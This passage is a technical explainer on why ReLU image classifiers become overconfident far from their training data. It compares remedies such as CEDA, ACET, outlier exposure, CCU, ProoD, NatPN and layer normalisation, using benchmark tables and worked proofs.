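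Hein and colleagues looked at the images the search found and saw no structure like that of a real digit or animal, even though a radius of 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range, might conceivably be large enough to produce one. The search slows training because it adds 40 passes through the network for each noise image. An ACET batch therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as a CEDA batch.

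### Results on CIFAR-10

Hein and colleagues trained ordinary, CEDA and ACET networks on four datasets. These are the mean confidences of the three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Test images | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarially chosen noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
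| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |

CEDA worked as intended on fresh noise images, where its confidence is 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. But when the researchers searched the ball around each noise image for the most confident point, this time with 200 steps, they found points where the CEDA network was almost certain. ACET mostly removed these points. A search can miss a confident point, though, so ACET's 0.112 is a lower bound on the true worst case. The next section covers a comparison that includes ACET and uses guaranteed bounds.

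The FPR95 for house numbers fell from 78% to 15% with CEDA and 12% with ACET, although neither method used house numbers in training. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs show other kinds of animals and objects, the FPR95 was between 71% and 72% for all three networks.

The other datasets show a similar split. For a network trained on digits, ACET lowered mean confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.654 to 0.239, but on handwritten letters only from 0.821 to 0.752. Some of that remaining confidence is reasonable, because a handwritten "o" can look exactly like a zero.

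The methods cost little accuracy, as the test errors show:

| Training data | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51% | 0.74% | 0.66% |
| SVHN | 3.53% | 3.50% | 3.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97% | 32.74% | 32.24% |

Hein and colleagues describe this as almost no difference, which is fair for three of the datasets. On MNIST, however, CEDA misclassified 74 of 10,000 digits and the ordinary network misclassified 51. The difference is only 23 digits, but it means CEDA made 45% more mistakes.

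Although its training did not aim for this, ACET also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 test images that Hein and colleagues had altered slightly to make the network misclassify them. Mean confidence on these images fell from 1.000 to 0.633, but the AUROC for telling them from unaltered images was only 0.512, about the same as guessing.

### Why noise teaches little about near neighbours

A network can satisfy the noise penalty without learning anything about unfamiliar photographs. Suppose it multiplies all its logits by a switch that equals 1 when an image contains natural edges and textures and 0 when it contains only blurred noise. On noise, all the logits are then zero and the penalty is at its minimum. The logits don't change on training photographs, or on a photograph of a camel, since it also has natural edges and textures. If the network was confident that the camel was a horse, it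 still is, and the loss does not penalize this.

To become less confident on the camel, the network would have to learn how camels differ from horses, and blurred noise contains no examples of that difference. House numbers are probably easier because they are simple, often blurry images with little fine texture, so what the network learned to detect in noise may partly apply to them.

Even with ACET's search, training on noise covers almost none of the space of possible images. The search around each noise image covers a ball of radius 0.3, which on a 32 × 32 colour image spans at most 0.6 of the range of each of the 3,072 values. The ball therefore contains at most $0.6^{3072}$ of all valid images, or about one in $10^{681}$. No feasible number of such balls would cover a meaningful part of the space, so any benefit on real photographs must come from features they share with the noise.

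Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained a classifier to be unsure about images distorted with noise. The classifier "quickly memorized this statistical pattern" and was no better than before at detecting other unfamiliar images.

### Scaling up an ACET network

CEDA and ACET change a network's weights but leave it a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. Hein and colleagues repeated their scaling test on the ACET networks to see how far away they now became certain. The medians for the ordinary networks had been 1.5, 28.1, 8.1 and 9.9, in the order of the table.

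| Training data | Median α for 99.9% confidence, ACET | Share above 95% after clipping, ACET |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 0.0% |

On CIFAR-100, ACET didn't change the median, but clipping the scaled images back to valid pixel values reduced the share with more than 95% confidence from 99.8% to zero. ACET evidently lowered confidence inside the valid range, where its training noise lies, but didn't measurably change how far outside that range certainty begins. That is enough for a photograph, but it wouldn't protect a hospital network from a creatinine reading in the wrong unit. On SVHN, half of the images still got more than 95% confidence even after clipping.

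The MNIST figure is so large that it needs a different explanation. With ten classes, 99.9% confidence requires the top logit to lead by about 7 to 9, depending on how many classes are nearly tied for second. If the lead grows at a constant rate and reaches that size only at α = 3 × 10¹⁵, it grows by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per unit of α. The rows of the matrix V for the top class and the second-place class then have almost the same dot product with the noise image. The most likely reason is that the rows themselves are almost equal, which the theorem's condition excludes.

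The exact number probably means little, and reading it as "practically never" is safer than reading it as a measured slope. Neighbouring single-precision numbers around 3 × 10¹⁵ are 268 million apart, so if the test used single-precision arithmetic, rounding errors could easily create a lead of 9.

Hein and colleagues wrote that it was "completely open" how training could enforce equal rows. On MNIST, ACET seems to have nearly done this by accident. Digits are a few bright strokes on a black background, so a network can tell them from noise by their total brightness. A unit that turns off when an image is bright all over stays off as that image is scaled up. If enough units do this, almost only constants reach the last layer, and ACET has trained these to give uniform confidence. Photographs are often bright all over, so a CIFAR-10 network can't tell them from noise this way.

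This explanation is a guess, and the test would support it only for a narrow set of directions. Nearly every image of uniform noise lies at an angle of about 30° to a blank white image, so all the trials moved in roughly the same direction, and a single dead region could explain them all. Still, the result suggests that the equal-rows condition, which looks like a technicality for ordinary networks, can nearly fail when training rewards constant output.

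### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the noise with real data. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a large and varied collection of unrelated images or texts to the training and penalises the network for departing from equal probabilities on them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\Big].$$

Here x is a training image with label y, and x′ is an outlier. Like CEDA's penalty, the second term is smallest when every class has the same probability, but it gives a much stronger correction when the network is already certain about an outlier. At a confidence of 0.999 with ten classes, raising the top logit by a small amount h raises CEDA's penalty by only 0.001h and this one by 0.899h. The weak correction matters less for CEDA, which starts with an untrained network, than it would for outlier exposure,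 which usually fine-tunes a trained one.

For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Hendrycks and colleagues took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing images that also appear in CIFAR. Fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network with these outliers for ten passes through its training data raised its average AUROC over eight kinds of unfamiliar input from 0.893 to 0.978. Its test error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they used the outliers from the start of training instead, the test error was 4.26%.

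On CIFAR-100 images, the AUROC rose from 0.879 to 0.933, whereas ACET had lowered it slightly, from 0.856 to 0.852. Training on real outlier images can therefore help a network detect unfamiliar images that resemble its training data. But this was a favourable case, because both CIFAR datasets came from the same Tiny Images collection as the outliers. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10 images instead, the AUROC rose only from 0.754 to 0.757. For a network trained on 365 kinds of scene, it rose from 0.615 to 0.631 on 69 kinds the network hadn't seen.

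The variety of the outliers matters more than their quantity. Using ten CIFAR-100 classes as outliers for a CIFAR-10 network gave an AUPR of 78.5% (AUPR is another detection score where higher is better). Using thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, but using fifty raised it only to 85.3%. With the Tiny Images outliers, 50,000 images worked almost as well as the full collection.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested outlier exposure together with temperature scaling. They used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and counted every prediction on an unfamiliar image as wrong. With temperature scaling alone, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps extra weight, was 19.4% for CIFAR-10 and 22.3% for SVHN. Adding outlier exposure before fitting the temperature reduced the gap to 9.3% and 4.8%. They fitted the temperature on familiar images in both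 cases, so the improvement came from what the network had learned about outliers.

### Where training with outliers stands

Later benchmarks are stricter about keeping the outliers used in training separate from those used in testing. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, made sure that no category appeared in both. They divided the unfamiliar images into near ones, which are hard to tell from the training data, and far ones, such as textures, which are easier. These are the AUROCs for three ways of using softmax confidence:

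| Training data and test | Unmodified | Temperature scaling | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.907 | 0.910 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.803 | 0.809 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.778 | 0.787 | 0.814 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.833 | 0.837 | 0.848 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.901 | 0.908 | 0.890 |

Temperature scaling never adds more than 0.01. Outlier exposure helps a lot on the CIFAR datasets but hardly at all on ImageNet-200, a set of 200 ImageNet classes, where it slightly worsens detection of far images. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble them. The large gain on near images for CIFAR-100 fits this conclusion, since one of the two near test sets is very similar to the training outliers.

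Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, attribute part of the weakness to the uniform target. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and a target that gives every class equal probability discards this similarity. Their method instead trains the network towards a copy of its own prediction, softened with a learned temperature. On CIFAR-100, this lowered the FPR95 from 54.8% to 46.1% for far images, but only from 30.7% to 30.1% for near ones. On far images for ImageNet-200, its FPR95 was 33.1%, worse than the 25.3% for LogitNorm, which trains without outliers.

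According to Zhang and colleagues, no method that trains on outliers had succeeded on the full ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, by 2023. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives results as of November 2026. On ImageNet, plain outlier exposure had an AUROC of 0.816, better than the 0.767 of ordinary softmax confidence but well below the 0.881 of the best post-hoc method, which measures distances between features. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure still did better than the best post-hoc method, with 0.975 against 0.959. The ImageNet methods are not entirely comparable, because the post-hoc methods ran on a network with 68.7% accuracy, while the network fine-tuned with outlier exposure had 75.9%.

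Shen and colleagues do better by using outliers to shape the network's features instead of its probabilities. They fit one small set of directions to the features of familiar images and another to those of outliers, then check which set reconstructs a new image's features more accurately. This raised the AUROC to 0.911 on ImageNet and 0.987 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-10 each pass through the training data took 18% longer than with plain outlier exposure. But the advantage depends on the outliers. When they used 100 ImageNet classes as familiar and 800 others as outliers, the method's AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.858 for plain outlier exposure, although its FPR95 was better.

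### What it costs

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy on familiar images only slightly. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop of 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points on all three datasets. Some variants lower it more. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one that generates especially difficult outliers had an accuracy of 79.9% on ImageNet-200, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary network.

The larger drawback is lower accuracy when familiar things look different. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same outliers as Zhang and colleagues and tested it on shifted images whose original labels still applied. Its accuracy was more than 10% lower than an ordinary network's. They attribute this to training the network to be uncertain over such a wide range of inputs. The method could therefore be a poor choice for a clinic with a new scanner, which would want correct diagnoses from the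 new images and not just a warning that they look unusual. The outliers also didn't help the network detect handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs it had trained on.

The network may also learn to recognise the outlier collection itself, because photographs from two collections can differ in sharpness or colour as well as in subject. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) warns that detectors tend to overfit such differences. *BootOOD* (2025) says that even a carefully chosen collection may miss the fine distinctions needed to detect outliers that closely resemble the training data.

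Sometimes no suitable collection exists. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a system that detects defects in industrial machines from their sound. Healthy machines are easy to record, but defects are rare, so varied recordings of them are hard to get. Engineers could generate noise instead, as CEDA does, but a machine with a worn bearing sounds much more like a healthy machine than like noise.

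## Models whose confidence must fall or level off with distance

A ReLU network trained on noise or outliers can still become certain about scaled inputs. One way to prevent this is to use a model with a different structure. The oldest example is the radial basis function (RBF) network, whose logits shrink as the input moves away from the training data.

### Radial basis functions

An RBF network stores its N training examples and computes the logit of class k as

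$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} a_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}.$$

Each term is a bump centred on one training example $x_l$. The number γ sets how narrow the bumps are, and the learned coefficient $a_{kl}$ sets how much each bump counts for class k.

Hein and colleagues proved that such a network becomes unsure far from its data. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored example, and let A be the largest total difference between the coefficients of two classes:

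$$A = \max_{j,k} \sum_{l=1}^{N} |a_{jl} - a_{kl}|.$$

By their Theorem 3.2, the probability of every class is within ε of 1/K if

$$r^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The proof first bounds the gap between any two logits. No bump is higher than $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at x, so the gap is at most $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, which is at most $\ln(1+K\varepsilon)$ by the condition. The probability of class k is one divided by the sum of $e^{f_j - f_k}$ over all K classes j, and each term of that sum lies between $1/(1+K\varepsilon)$ and $1+K\varepsilon$. The probability is therefore at most $(1+K\varepsilon)/K = 1/K + \varepsilon$ and at least $1/(K(1+K\varepsilon)) \ge 1/K - \varepsilon$.

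With K = 10, ε = 0.01, A = 100 and γ = 1, the required distance is 2.64. Any input further than that from every training example gets a confidence of at most 0.11. Larger coefficients increase the distance slowly, because A appears inside a logarithm. Raising A from 100 to a million increases the distance only to 4.02.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, call plain distance a relatively bad measure of how alike two images are, so RBF networks are not an easy solution. Suppose a stored image shows a white vertical stroke on black, one pixel wide and 20 pixels high. Moving the stroke sideways by one pixel changes 40 pixels, a distance of about 6.3, while erasing it changes only 20, a distance of about 4.5. For any γ, the bump centred on the stored image is therefore higher at a blank image than at the shifted stroke. With γ = 1, its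 height at the shifted stroke is $e^{-40}$, so the network would be unsure about almost every new digit.

A convolutional ReLU network applies the same detector at every position, so a small shift affects it much less than it affects an RBF network. This is probably the main reason RBF networks did not replace ReLU networks. Another reason is the computation required, since the network in the theorem compares each new input with every training example, which for ImageNet would mean 1.3 million photographs. Hein and colleagues called finding a similar guarantee for neural networks a very important open problem.

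### Two densities

Meinke and Hein kept the ReLU classifier and used distance only to decide how much weight its output should get. Their model, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), estimates the density of familiar inputs, $p_{in}$, and the density of other inputs, $p_{out}$. They fitted $p_{out}$ to 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection also used for outlier exposure. CCU then mixes the classifier's probabilities with the uniform distribution:

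$$p(k \mid x) = w(x)\, p_f(k \mid x) + \frac{1 - w(x)}{K}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{in}(x) + \lambda\, p_{out}(x)}.$$

Here $p_f$ is the classifier's softmax probability, and λ is the assumed ratio of other inputs to familiar ones, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The uniform part is the same for every class, so mixing it in doesn't change the predicted class.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The guarantee requires every Gaussian in $p_{out}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{in}$. Meinke and Hein enforced this at every training step by widening any Gaussian in $p_{out}$ that was less than twice as wide as the widest in $p_{in}$.

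A one-dimensional example shows why the wider density wins. Let $p_{in}$ be a single Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and $p_{out}$ one with standard deviation 2, both centred at 0. Their ratio is

$$\frac{p_{in}(x)}{p_{out}(x)} = 2\,e^{-x^2/2 \,+\, x^2/8} = 2\,e^{-3x^2/8}.$$

If there are ten classes and the classifier is completely certain everywhere, CCU's confidence is 0.700 at x = 0, 0.158 at x = 3 and 0.1002 at x = 5. Moving the centre of the wide Gaussian adds a term proportional to x to the exponent, but the x² term still outweighs it at large distances. If the two Gaussians had the same width, the x² terms would cancel. The familiar density would then dominate in one direction, and the confidence there would rise back towards one.

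The 0.700 at the centre is low only because the example has a single input. For an image with 3,072 values, the factor of 2 in front of the exponential becomes $2^{3072}$, so the weight w can be very close to 1 on images similar to the training data.

For an exact guarantee, take an input z and its nearest training example x*. Let μ and σ be the centre and standard deviation of the familiar Gaussian that is closest to z relative to its width, and let S be the sum of the peak heights of all the familiar Gaussians. Choose any Gaussian in $p_{out}$, with centre ν, standard deviation θ and peak height β, and let Δ = θ²/σ² − 1. Every class then has a probability of at most (1 + ε)/K if

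$$d(z, x^*) \;\ge\; d(x^*, \mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\Delta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{S}{\beta}\right)}.$$

The printed theorem lacks the 2 under the last root, although the steps of its proof produce it. The one-dimensional example confirms that the 2 belongs there. With a training example at 0 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives a distance of 4.47, where the confidence is 0.101, as required. Without the 2, the distance would be 3.16, where the confidence is still 0.141. The correction doesn't affect the limit, which is uniform confidence in every direction.

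To compute the distance d, Meinke and Hein rescale each direction by how much the training images vary along it, so common kinds of variation count for less than they would in plain pixel distance.

CCU also provides a bound for a whole ball of inputs, which a test on individual images can't do. For every x within distance R of $x_0$,

$$p(k \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\lambda + K b}{\lambda + b}, \qquad b = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-r_i^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-s_l^2/2\theta_l^2}},$$

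where $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_l$ are the peak heights. The distance $r_i$ runs from the centre of a familiar Gaussian to the nearest point of the ball, and $s_l$ runs from the centre of a wide Gaussian to the furthest point. No single input can usually be both, so the bound is cautious. For the inputs between 4 and 6 in the example, it gives 0.151, while the highest confidence there is 0.104.

### An attack on noise images

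Meinke and Hein used these balls to test other methods. For each of five image datasets, they drew 200 images of uniform noise and computed the largest ball around each one in which CCU's confidence is guaranteed to stay below 1.1 times the uniform level. They then searched each ball for the input that the method being tested rated as most familiar, taking 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. The attack succeeded if that input scored as more familiar than the median test image.

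The attack succeeded on all 200 images, on every dataset, against an ordinary network, ODIN, outlier exposure and three other methods. It succeeded on 72.5% to 100% of the images against a method that switches off random units at test time. Against ACET, it succeeded on 3.0% of the images for the house-number dataset, 3.5% for CIFAR-100 and none for the other three datasets. It never succeeded against CCU.

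CCU couldn't have failed, because Meinke and Hein used its guarantee to choose the balls. The result is more informative about the other methods, since noise should be the easiest input to reject. It also shows how much ACET depends on its training images. In this version, training searched for confident points around web pictures. When Meinke and Hein trained ACET around uniform noise instead, the attack succeeded on 64.5% of the images for CIFAR-10 and 96.5% for CIFAR-100. ACET's training limits the change to each pixel, whereas the attack used the rescaled distance, so the two searches covered mostly different images.

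On ordinary unfamiliar images, CCU only roughly matched outlier exposure. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.982 on house numbers and 0.942 on CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.988 and 0.953 for outlier exposure. Its clearest advantage was on blurred noise, where it scored 0.946 and outlier exposure 0.869 with networks trained on CIFAR-100. A mixture of 100 Gaussians over pixel values can distinguish photographs from images that look nothing like them, but it is too crude to distinguish a camel from a horse. The mixtures also fit some familiar images poorly, and CCU gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 0.11, close to the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.

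However, CCU can make confidence fall as inputs are scaled up, which recalibration can't. Its guarantee holds for any classifier, so a hospital could fit the two densities to its patient records and attach them to a network it has already trained. It wouldn't need a collection of outliers, since Meinke and Hein suggest a single Gaussian for $p_{out}$ when inputs have no upper limit. This would be a post-hoc method that uses the input as well as the network's output.

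### A small network in place of the densities

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, kept CCU's mixing formula but replaced the two densities with a small ReLU network, the discriminator. They trained it to tell familiar images from outliers. Their model, ProoD, computes the weight of the classifier's output as

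$$w(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g(x)}}, \qquad g(x) = \langle u, h(x)\rangle + b,$$

where h(x) holds the outputs of the discriminator's last hidden layer. It may seem odd to rely on another ReLU network, since an ordinary one could become certain that a scaled input is familiar. ProoD prevents this by making every entry of u negative.

The last hidden layer uses plain ReLUs, so its outputs are never negative. Along a ray αx, the discriminator eventually enters its last linear region, where these outputs have the form αUx + d for a fixed matrix U and vector d. A negative entry of Ux would eventually make the corresponding output negative, so every entry must be at least zero. If Ux isn't the zero vector, at least one output grows without limit. Its weight is negative, so the same growth that makes an ordinary network certain sends g to minus infinity, w to zero and ProoD's confidence to 1/K.

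A discriminator with g(x) = 6 − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) does this for the two-input example. At (2, 1) the weight is 0.953, and the confidence falls only from 0.731 to 0.720. At (20, 10) the weight is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$, and the confidence falls from 0.99995 to 0.5.

The condition on Ux fails in the quadrant where both inputs are negative. Both of the discriminator's units are off there, so the weight stays at 0.998 at every distance. If the classifier's last layer adds 3 to the first logit, the mixed confidence stays at 0.951 throughout that quadrant. The confidence can't get arbitrarily close to one, because g never exceeds b. With b = 6, a two-class model's confidence is capped at 0.9988, but this cap is too high to be useful by itself.

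To check whether such dead regions occur in practice, Meinke and colleagues searched for 100 directions in which the discriminator rated distant inputs as most familiar, using 40,000 gradient steps for each. Even in the worst direction, the weight fell to zero as distance increased. This is good evidence that dead regions are hard to find, although 100 directions are few in a space with 3,072 dimensions.

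ProoD also limits how confident an attacker can make the model by slightly changing an unfamiliar image. Layer by layer, one computes the lowest and highest values each unit of the discriminator could take if every pixel changed by up to 0.01, using the ranges from one layer to compute those in the next. The final range gives an upper limit on w, and hence on the confidence, for every such change. Meinke and colleagues trained the discriminator to keep this limit low on outliers.

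The table compares networks trained on CIFAR-10. The "attacked" columns give the AUROC after the researchers changed each unfamiliar image to raise the network's confidence, so a better attack could lower these values further. No attack within the allowed range can lower ProoD's AUROC below its value in the last column.

| Unfamiliar images | Outlier exposure | ProoD | Outlier exposure, attacked | ACET, attacked | ProoD, guaranteed |
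|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.911 | 0.898 | 0.009 | 0.040 | 0.461 |
| House numbers | 0.973 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.046 | 0.533 |
| Classrooms | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.583 |
| Blurred noise | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.015 | 0.402 | 0.382 |

ProoD's accuracy was 94.99%, practically the same as an ordinary network's 95.01%. An earlier method that applied the same kind of bound to the classifier itself reached only about 87%. On three of the four kinds of image, ProoD's guaranteed score is far above the scores of outlier exposure and ACET under attack, but on blurred noise ACET's is slightly higher. Even the better guarantees are weak. An AUROC of 0.533 is barely better than guessing, and for CIFAR-100 networks the guaranteed values were only 0.09 to 0.23. Meinke and colleagues say that no current method, including theirs, can give a useful guarantee for the false positive rate under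 attack.

ProoD normally trains the classifier together with the finished discriminator, but it was also tested with a network that had already been through outlier exposure. This left the accuracy unchanged and weakened the guarantees only slightly, for example from 0.461 to 0.447 on CIFAR-100 images. The limit along a ray doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained, so ProoD can repair an existing network's behaviour on scaled inputs. However, training the discriminator requires outliers, which not every application has.

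### Density in feature space

A density over pixels is crude because it knows nothing about the task. NatPN, the model behind the theorem in *PRESCRIBE*, measures density among the features that a ReLU network extracts. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, treat this density, multiplied by a constant, as a number of imaginary observations n(x). They combine these with K imaginary observations spread evenly over the K classes:

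$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{1 + n(x)\,q_k(x)}{K + n(x)},$$

where $q_k$ is the softmax probability computed from the features. Suppose there are ten classes and the softmax is certain. With n = 1,000 the confidence is 0.991, with n = 10 it is 0.55, and with n = 0.1 it is 0.109. The softmax part can still become certain on a scaled input, but it no longer counts for anything if n tends to zero.

Under the conditions of their theorem, n does tend to zero along almost every ray. In the last region the features are αVx + a, where V now has one row per feature, so they move off to infinity unless Vx is zero. If the density has bounded slope, it must tend to zero as the features move away. Wherever such a density reaches some level ε, it stays above ε/2 in a surrounding ball of fixed size, which holds at least a fixed amount of probability. Since the total probability is one, only finitely many of these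 balls can be separate, so the density must stay below ε beyond some distance.

Charpentier and colleagues assume that the rows of V are linearly independent, and they cite the condition of Hein and colleagues to argue that this is realistic. But that condition requires only that no two rows be equal, which is much weaker. In the quadrant of the two-input example where only x₁ is positive, the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 0), which differ but are not independent. The theorem doesn't need independence, though. The features stay constant with distance only if Vx = 0, and unless V is entirely zero, the inputs that satisfy this have no volume. NatPN therefore fails to become uncertain only where all of its features are constant.

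Experiments agree with the theorem. Charpentier and colleagues trained NatPN on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images whose pixel values they had not normalised to the range from 0 to 1, the kind of scaled input that the guarantee covers. With n(x) as the score, NatPN's AUPR was 0.949, compared with 0.892 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.497 for a network with randomly switched-off units. Results were mixed on unfamiliar images of normal scale. NatPN scored 0.778 against the ensemble's 0.825 on photographs of house numbers, and 0.769 against 0.742 on photographs of celebrities' faces.

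The features are one reason for this. Charpentier and colleagues warn that a NatPN model trained to classify shapes will probably miss a change of colour, because its features need not record colour. The same problem arises when a network's features for dogs and cats overlap, as in Li and colleagues' experiment.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is designed to keep such differences from disappearing. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which two inputs have strongly correlated outputs only if they are close. The average logits are sums of bumps around the training features, much as in an RBF network. Far from those features, the average logits return to zero and their uncertainty returns to a preset level.

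This only helps if inputs that are far apart still have features that are far apart. A residual layer computes h + r(h), and SNGP limits how much r can stretch distances. If r multiplies every distance by at most 0.9, the layer preserves at least a tenth of the distance between two inputs. Ten such layers guarantee only one ten-billionth of the original distance. This lower bound still grows without limit as an input is scaled up, but it guarantees almost no separation between images of a dog and a cat. To save computation, SNGP also approximates the Gaussian process with a fixed set of random cosine functions. Cosines don't decay with distance, so in practice the average logits stay bounded far from the data without necessarily approaching zero.

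### Layer normalisation

Many networks already contain a component that stops their logits from growing, although its designers added it to make training easier. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's n features and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_i = \frac{h_i - \bar{h}}{s}, \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} h_j, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}(h_j - \bar{h})^2.$$

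Multiplying all the features by ten also multiplies their mean and standard deviation by ten, so the normalised features don't change. Suppose the features along a ray are 2α, α and 3, where the 3 comes from a bias. At α = 1 they are 2, 1 and 3, which normalise to 0, −1.22 and 1.22. As α grows, the bias matters less, and the normalised features tend to 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If these are the logits, the predicted class changes from 3 to 1, and the network's confidence approaches 0.72.

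The bound that Ziomek and colleagues proved applies to networks that predict a number. They assume fully connected layers of infinite width and an activation φ that satisfies $\varphi(\lambda t) = \lambda^m \varphi(t)$ for every positive λ and some m above one half. The ReLU satisfies this with m = 1, and an appendix extends the result to most other popular activations. Gradient descent with small steps must minimise the squared error until it converges. Averaged over the random starting weights, the trained network's output is then

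$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, \Theta(x, x_i).$$

The function Θ, called the neural tangent kernel, measures how much training on example $x_i$ changes the output at x. The coefficients $c_i$ depend only on the training data and the architecture. They are finite because the matrix of values $\Theta(x_i, x_j)$ is also assumed to have no zero eigenvalue.

Without layer normalisation, Θ grows as x is scaled up, and Ziomek and colleagues show that the output is then unbounded for some training sets. With a single normalisation layer anywhere in the network, Θ(x, x) is at most some constant C. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives |Θ(x, $x_i$)| ≤ C, so the output can't exceed C times the sum of the $|c_i|$, however far x is from the data.

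In tests on small networks, the position of the normalisation layer made little difference. When the data followed a straight line, the normalised networks did worse than the plain one because they levelled off, while the plain one correctly continued the trend.

The theorem doesn't cover classifiers, but a simpler argument does when a single linear layer follows the normalisation. The n normalised features form a vector of length √n, so the gap between the logits of classes j and k is at most

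$$\sqrt{n}\,\lVert w_j - w_k\rVert + |b_j - b_k|,$$

where w and b are the last layer's weights and biases. With 100 features, equal biases and weight vectors a distance of 2 apart, the gap can reach 20. In a two-class network, that is a confidence only two billionths short of one. Bounded logits rule out the limit in the theorem of Hein and colleagues but still allow a confidence of 0.999999998, and nothing in the formula pulls the confidence towards 1/K as the input moves away.

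The bound also depends on the weights that training finds. Ziomek and colleagues prove that no single limit bounds the outputs of all normalised networks that minimise the training loss. Their guarantee comes from combining layer normalisation with gradient descent.

### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind language models, usually apply layer normalisation or a close variant just before the output layer. The bound on the gap therefore applies to them, whatever happens in the earlier layers. Their confidence can't tend to one as an input grows, but it can still be extremely high.

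A language model's input also cannot be scaled. It is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and the model looks up a fixed vector for each one. Multiplying these vectors by ten gives vectors that match no token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are enormously many possible inputs but still a finite number, so the logits would have a maximum even without normalisation.

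A language model's finite vocabulary and normalisation rule out scaled inputs, but not other kinds of unfamiliar input. A question about a drug that doesn't exist consists of ordinary tokens, and the model can still answer it confidently. The theorem therefore can't be used to predict whether language models will be overconfident on unfamiliar text.

Transformers that take numbers as input, such as pixel values or laboratory results, can still receive scaled inputs. Normalisation then keeps the logits bounded but may hide the rest of the input. Suppose a layer normalises three features of a patient's record together, and a unit error has raised one of them to 1,000 while the others are 1 and 2. The normalised values are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A second patient with the 1 and the 2 swapped has the same values to two decimal places, so the network can hardly distinguish the two patients and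 gives both nearly the same confidence, which may be high.

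## Gaussian uncertainty on the last layer

Training ends with one setting of a network's weights, although many others would have fitted the training data about as well. These settings mostly give similar predictions on familiar inputs but can give very different ones far from the data. The last-layer Laplace approximation of Kristiadi and colleagues averages the predictions over plausible settings, which lowers the confidence when the predictions differ.

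Suppose three settings of the last layer's weights give a two-class network logits of 4, 5 and 6 for a familiar image, where a positive logit favours class 1. The probabilities of class 1 are 0.982, 0.993 and 0.998, and their average is 0.991. For a distant input, the same settings might give 60, 10 and −40. Each setting now gives one class a probability of almost 1, but the third favours class 2, so the average probability of class 1 is only 0.667. If the input moves ten times further away and the logits become 600, 100 and −400, the average is still 0.667.

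### Building the Gaussian

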